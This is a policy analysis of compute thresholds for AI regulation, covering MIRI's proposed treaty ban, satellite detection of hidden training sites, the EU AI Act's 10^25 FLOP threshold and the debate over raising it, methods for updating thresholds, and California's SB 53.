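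Covering those small runs would take many more reviewers. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, compared with about 30 above 10^25. Rahman and colleagues had counted hundreds above 10^22 by March 2024. These counts cover published models, whereas the treaty applies to every training run, including undisclosed experiments. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $10,000, so a single research team could start dozens in a year. If 5,000 such runs started worldwide each year and each lasted a week, reviewers would have to oversee about 96 at any time.

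A treaty body backed by two superpowers might be able to monitor every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues note that international inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. The EU's AI Office has too few staff to monitor that many runs closely, and trying to would leave less time for the largest models.

The burden on universities would depend on where the threshold is set. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues found in 2024, companies made 71 alone, academic institutions made two alone, and companies and academic institutions made six together. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have affected few academic projects at the time. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would affect many more, because a training run of that size costs about as much as a few good computers.

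### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Governments can usually correct a rule after an accident shows that it was too weak. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence is different because humanity might not survive the first failure. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction once AI could outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent risk justifies stopping, since governments impose strict controls on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times smaller.

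But the survey answers are about AI that outperforms people at everything, so they don't give the probability of a catastrophe from a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Knowing how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't remove the need for that probability. If missing a dangerous model is a billion times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a one-in-a-billion chance of danger is enough to justify a ban. Nobody can rule out such a chance at 10^22 or 10^20 FLOP either, so an argument based only on the size of the loss leads to a ban on nearly all training.

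MIRI avoids that conclusion by also considering the downsides of a low threshold. Its researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI it can without much added risk of catastrophe, and warn that setting the threshold too low would give up an enormous amount of value. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give authoritarian governments new powers to abuse. But they think a race to superintelligence is more likely than the treaty to concentrate power permanently. Their case for a ban rests more on that comparison than on anything known about models at 10^24 FLOP.

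### Detecting small training runs

If a ban applies at a lower compute threshold, a smaller data centre can break it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes. Satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it needs about 10 megawatts and large cooling equipment. A site a tenth as large is harder to identify because its cooling equipment resembles that on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward features.

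The table shows how long each site would take to reach two possible bans, with chips running at 40 percent of top speed.

| Hidden site | Chance of detection by satellite | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Good, unless the owner disguises it | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Poor | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | Almost none | 10 months | 79 years |

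Satellites alone could therefore help enforce a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, since a site too small for them to detect would take impractically long to finish one. They would be nearly useless for enforcing a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a site with 1,000 chips could finish an illegal run in a month. The detection limit of about 10,000 chips comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

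Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on other methods, including sales records, compulsory declarations, tracking every new chip from the factory, and rewards for whistleblowers. These could work for chips made after the treaty begins, but older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect about a million to remain untraced even after more work. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about a thousandth of that untraced million.

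MIRI acknowledges that a limit of 16 chips "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says that ease of monitoring did not weigh heavily in its choice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post argued that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could do the training in 27 hours, and no government could prevent it. The commenter concluded that any plan has to work without enforcing a limit that low.

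### A ban and a report need different levels

Comparing the treaty's 10^24 with the EU's 10^25 is misleading, because the treaty forbids companies from training models above its threshold, while the EU only requires extra work from them. Another commenter thought the thresholds in existing law reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis, and one of MIRI's researchers agreed. That is partly fair, since officials chose 10^25 and 10^26 mainly for how they compared with GPT-4's training compute. But those officials were also deciding which companies to question, which requires less evidence than deciding what to forbid.

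The rule for weighing mistaken checks against missed dangers shows how far apart the two levels should be. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, banning a harmless one would waste $50 million of benefits, and a report would cost $50,000. A ban that always worked would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above about 1 in 200. A report would be worthwhile above about 1 in 20,000, a hundred times lower, even if it led to action in time in only one case out of ten.

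How far apart this puts the two thresholds in FLOP depends on how quickly danger rises with compute. If the chance of danger grows tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, the ban should start at 100 times the compute of the reporting level. If it rises more steeply, the two should be closer together. All three of the 2025 proposals that set both thresholds have a hundredfold gap, though this may only reflect a preference for round numbers. One sets supervision from 10^22 FLOP and a ban from 10^24, and the other two use 10^25 and 10^27.

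On these assumptions, someone who rejects a ban at 10^24 could consistently support reporting from 10^24, or even 10^23. A one- or two-page report giving the developer's name, the planned compute and the model's purpose would not require inspectors. It would also give governments the count of models that public trackers can no longer provide. The draft treaty has no requirement this simple. Its lower level works more like a licence, which two foreign governments can refuse, so it is a weak precedent for a simple reporting rule at 10^22.

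### What the models of 2026 add

The best new evidence comes from models just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, especially DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched GPT-5's overall capability score with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who wants to identify models as capable as GPT-5 can no longer rely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and even 10^25 FLOP misses at least one such model, whose training compute was a few percent too low.

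This evidence doesn't show that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with almost ten times that much, and an overall capability score doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. If the compute needed to match GPT-5 keeps falling threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP will be enough to do so in about May 2028. If it falls tenfold a year, as the comparison between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 suggests, that will happen around April 2027.

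MIRI wrote three months after GPT-5 came out that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense it meant, so even matching GPT-5 at 10^24 FLOP would not prove that a ban at that level was needed to prevent superintelligence. By then, though, AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. The 2026 results therefore support lower thresholds for reporting and testing more than they support the ban.

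Thorough danger tests are still missing for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP using current methods. Scher and colleagues propose that their treaty's technical body evaluate models from the monitored range and adjust the thresholds according to the results. Governments could start running the same tests now on open models of that size, without a treaty or a ban.

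## Raising and updating the level as training grows

Some experts and companies want the EU to raise its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 10^26. Erben and colleagues make the most detailed case in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. They think a compute threshold works well for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, but not for tracking a particular ability, because better methods keep reducing the compute an ability requires. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that "likely do not pose systemic risks".

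Their advice depends on that choice of aim. They also concede that it is unclear where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the EU wants to cover a broader range of models.

### Three criteria for a new threshold

Erben and colleagues propose three main criteria for setting the number:

- **Frontier coverage.** The threshold should catch a chosen number of the models trained with the most compute in each period between reviews. A study of the leading companies would determine how many.
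- **Stability between reviews.** The threshold should still catch roughly the right models when the next review begins. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it about doubles in six months, so a regulator that reviews twice a year should allow for a doubling.
- **The regulator's capacity.** The number of models caught should match the number that the regulator's staff can assess.

Based on public figures, neither 10^25 nor 10^26 FLOP meets the first criterion. In mid-2025, 33 known models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. A year later, the totals were 36 and three. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have come closer to the target. At least ten known models have had estimates above that level: Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus. But several of these models are old. Many of the estimates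 could also be wrong by a factor of two, so a threshold there would create more borderline cases.

The capacity criterion depends on how many models the EU has to assess. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The five leading American companies made 18 main releases without a compute figure in the year to June 2026. If each were a new model needing assessment, the unit could spend two staff-years on each. With 200 models a year, it would have about two staff-months for each.

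The public count has stayed far below the hundreds of models that Erben and colleagues feared, which weakens this part of their case. The EU could also hire more staff instead of covering fewer models. Its 2026 amendments to the AI Act require adequate resources for the AI Office, but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

The study also recommends that the regulator raise the threshold if assessments keep showing little risk in the models above it, and thoroughly document any serious risks that they reveal. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it has had little time to build up a record of findings.

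### Objections to 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption of systemic risk from 33 of the 36 known models above 10^25, leaving only Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, which come from two companies. GPT-5 would be exempt. If Anthropic's account of their training compute is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt too, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models would therefore miss many of them.

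This is the most serious objection, and it rests on evidence that came out after the study's experts had finished most of their work. They had assumed that leading companies would keep using efficiency gains to train larger models, as the industry had usually done.

The Commission could still designate individual models below 10^26. But under the presumption, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough to be an exception, whereas for a designation, the Commission has to gather the evidence. Raising the threshold would shift that work to the AI Office for every advanced model between 10^25 and 10^26, using up some of the capacity that the higher threshold was supposed to save.

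Old models can also be dealt with more narrowly. A developer can already contest the presumption by showing that its model has fallen well behind the best ones. The EU could make such challenges easier, or end the presumption automatically a few years after a model's release. Erben and colleagues mention rules based on a model's development date only as a complication regulators might face if they had to lower the threshold. An automatic expiry date would suit the Act's relative standard but would be risky if an old model had a dangerous ability.

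Older models have also placed little burden on their developers so far, because models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU therefore has some time to exempt them before then.

### Why updates pull in two directions

Under the European Commission's Article 51 text, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller training run can produce the same abilities, but more efficient hardware lets more companies afford a run of a given size, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

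Suppose the EU had raised its threshold in line with the four- to fivefold yearly growth that the study reports for 2018 to 2024. Over the three years from December 2023 to December 2026, the threshold would have risen from 10^25 to between

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP and 10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that followed the frontier by extending the historical trend would have been higher than this, so it would have covered no model with a public compute estimate. Some secret runs may be larger than Grok 4's.

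If the EU had instead tried to keep covering the same abilities, the threshold would have fallen to between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, using the earlier range of efficiency gains. The two aims would now require thresholds at least 370 times apart, and as much as 19,000 times apart with the faster rates. A regulator therefore has to decide which aim matters more before it can decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

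Erben and colleagues choose a threshold that follows the frontier. They expect abilities to spread to models trained with less compute, and want regulators to respond mainly with other tools. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models.

The rate of efficiency gains is also hard to measure. Researchers can estimate it with ablation studies, in which they remove one improvement at a time and see how much worse the model performs. Doing this with the largest models is too expensive, so the study raises the possibility that public authorities could pay for targeted experiments.

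### Four ways to keep a threshold up to date

A legislature can leave the threshold fixed, schedule reviews, let experts reassess it continuously, or tie it to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss the last three and say they could be combined.

| Method | Planning by companies | Number of models caught | Incentives to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Easiest, since the threshold is known years ahead | Grows as training runs do | Companies near the threshold gain from a lower estimate |
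| Scheduled review | Dates are known but results are not | Grows between reviews and falls after an increase | Companies can time announcements to influence a review |
| Continuous expert assessment | Hardest, since a change can come at any time | Experts can adjust it to the regulator's capacity | Companies can choose what to reveal to experts, and when |
| Frontier-relative threshold | Depends on competitors' training runs | Fairly steady unless one run is far ahead | Announcing one huge run raises the threshold for everyone |

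A fixed threshold gives companies a permanent advantage for staying just below it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that a company might avoid minor safety improvements if the extra training would push its model over the 10^25 threshold. Raising the threshold would only move this problem to larger models.

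Scheduled reviews limit how far the number of models above the threshold can grow before someone updates it. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, if training compute doubled between reviews, the number of models exceeding the threshold each year would rise by four or five. The real increase may be about half that, judging by the models of 2025.

Changes to the threshold can disrupt companies' plans because a large training run takes two to six months. A developer could plan a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP when the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If a review doubled the threshold before training ended, the developer would have prepared for duties that no longer applied. A reduction would be worse, because a company might suddenly have to meet duties it had not prepared for. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds to reduce such surprises.

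In the EU, twice-yearly changes would also be slow to take effect. The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months. A threshold chosen at one review might therefore not take effect until the next review began, so the Commission would have to forecast training compute about a year ahead instead of six months.

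**Continuous expert assessment** lets the regulator respond faster to a sudden improvement in methods. It also lets staff build expertise and keep in touch with developers, instead of starting over with each periodic committee. The study tentatively favors this option in its main text but recommends reviews twice a year in its summary. The two are compatible if specialists monitor developments all year and the regulator makes formal changes on fixed dates, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs.

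The disadvantages are uncertainty for companies and the cost of keeping enough experts. Experts also rely on what companies tell them, so a company could time the announcement of an impressive unreleased model to influence where the threshold is set.

**A frontier-relative threshold** would adjust automatically. If it were set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, it would have risen from 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3 to 5 × 10^25 after Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's newer estimates. A company's 4 × 10^25 FLOP run begun in the spring of 2025 would have started above the threshold and finished below it because a competitor had trained a larger model.

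If a single company disclosed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and every model now publicly known would be at or below it. A company with many smaller models would therefore have a reason to announce a huge run, because doing so could exempt them. A company with only one large model would have no such reason, and not disclosing it would keep the threshold low for its rivals.

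Erben and colleagues suggest using the growth trend of many leading models instead of a single run, which would make the threshold harder to manipulate. However, the calculation for 2023 to 2026 shows that a trend can be far off when growth in the known runs stops. A regulator could use confidential reports to measure the actual frontier, but companies would have to accept a threshold whose basis they could not check. Neither version would cover a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose abilities come from better methods.

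### The EU debate since January 2025

EU negotiators expected the rules to need changes. In a note on the draft compromise, the Council of the EU (2023) paired the numerical thresholds with a power for the Commission to adopt secondary legislation on technical details. The Commission can therefore raise or lower the thresholds without reopening the Act.

On January 20, 2025, France asked the EU to update its threshold, criteria and indicators before the duties on model providers began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The French government's paper proposed no new number. It also called for a pause in new legislation, which is consistent with updating the threshold through a delegated act. France had a commercial interest too, because its economy ministry was promoting start-ups such as Mistral. Both of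 Mistral's models on Epoch AI's list would be exempt if the threshold were 10^26.

The industry submission in the German lobby register asked for a compute threshold of 10^26 by August 2, 2025, with a capabilities test as an optional alternative. It acknowledged that current benchmarks go out of date quickly and have no common standard. An optional test would also let each company choose whichever method exempted its model. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, asked for regular revisions of the thresholds first and a capabilities-based approach in the long term.

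By July 2025, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Some people mainly concerned with safety also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers. He wanted it paired with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already lets developers contest the presumption, so he presumably meant a clearer or easier procedure. His support for a revision does not imply support for any particular number.

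The Commission planned to brief member states on its intentions at a meeting of the European AI Board on September 18, 2025. It preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, but Germany raised it in that context the following month. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that Germany wanted the criteria for systemic risk to include more than computing power, which is a different request from raising the threshold.

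In early 2026, it was unclear whether the Commission would change the compute threshold. An internal Commission document gave low priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. But LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the priorities and added that low priority did not necessarily rule out action that year. The Commission may have meant to study the threshold before deciding whether to change it.

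In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still made no commitment, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. A higher threshold would make the EU depend more on designation, but the designation criteria are a low priority. The Commission can still use the criteria already in the Act's annex, but developers would have less guidance on how it would apply them.

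The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, but none of them alters Article 51, which sets the threshold. One restates the Commission's power to change the threshold. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

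The threshold was therefore still 10^25 when the rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, a date reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have changed it by delegated act since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was criticized in October for the pace and resourcing of enforcement. On November 16 the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's advisory forum, which Uuk writes covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This is useful evidence for a decision on the threshold.

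The next practical deadline is August 2, 2027, when the older models have to comply. To raise the threshold by then, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act by about the start of May, or by the start of February if the Parliament or the Council used the full six months. It could act slightly later if both institutions said early that they would not object.

### California's yearly review

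California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can change the definitions, so companies would have plenty of warning, but the state could not respond quickly to a breakthrough.

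The law also gives the department three criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to work out early, ideally before training, whether the definition applies to them. It should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, now that the leading American developers no longer publish the figures an outsider would need.

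The department must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. After Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models, that requirement is a better reason to consider lowering the threshold below 10^26 or adding a test of capabilities than to raise the threshold. In 2025 it might have seemed a reason to raise the threshold as training runs grew. California's situation is almost the reverse of Europe's, where governments and companies have pushed for a higher number.

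Lowering the threshold would require companies the law already covers to produce model reports for more of their releases, and could extend the law to companies whose models are all below 10^26.

A change in California would not automatically apply in New York or Illinois, whose statutes contain their own 10^26 thresholds. The same model could then be covered in one state and exempt in another. SB 53 also requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes. There is currently no federal compute threshold for AI models.
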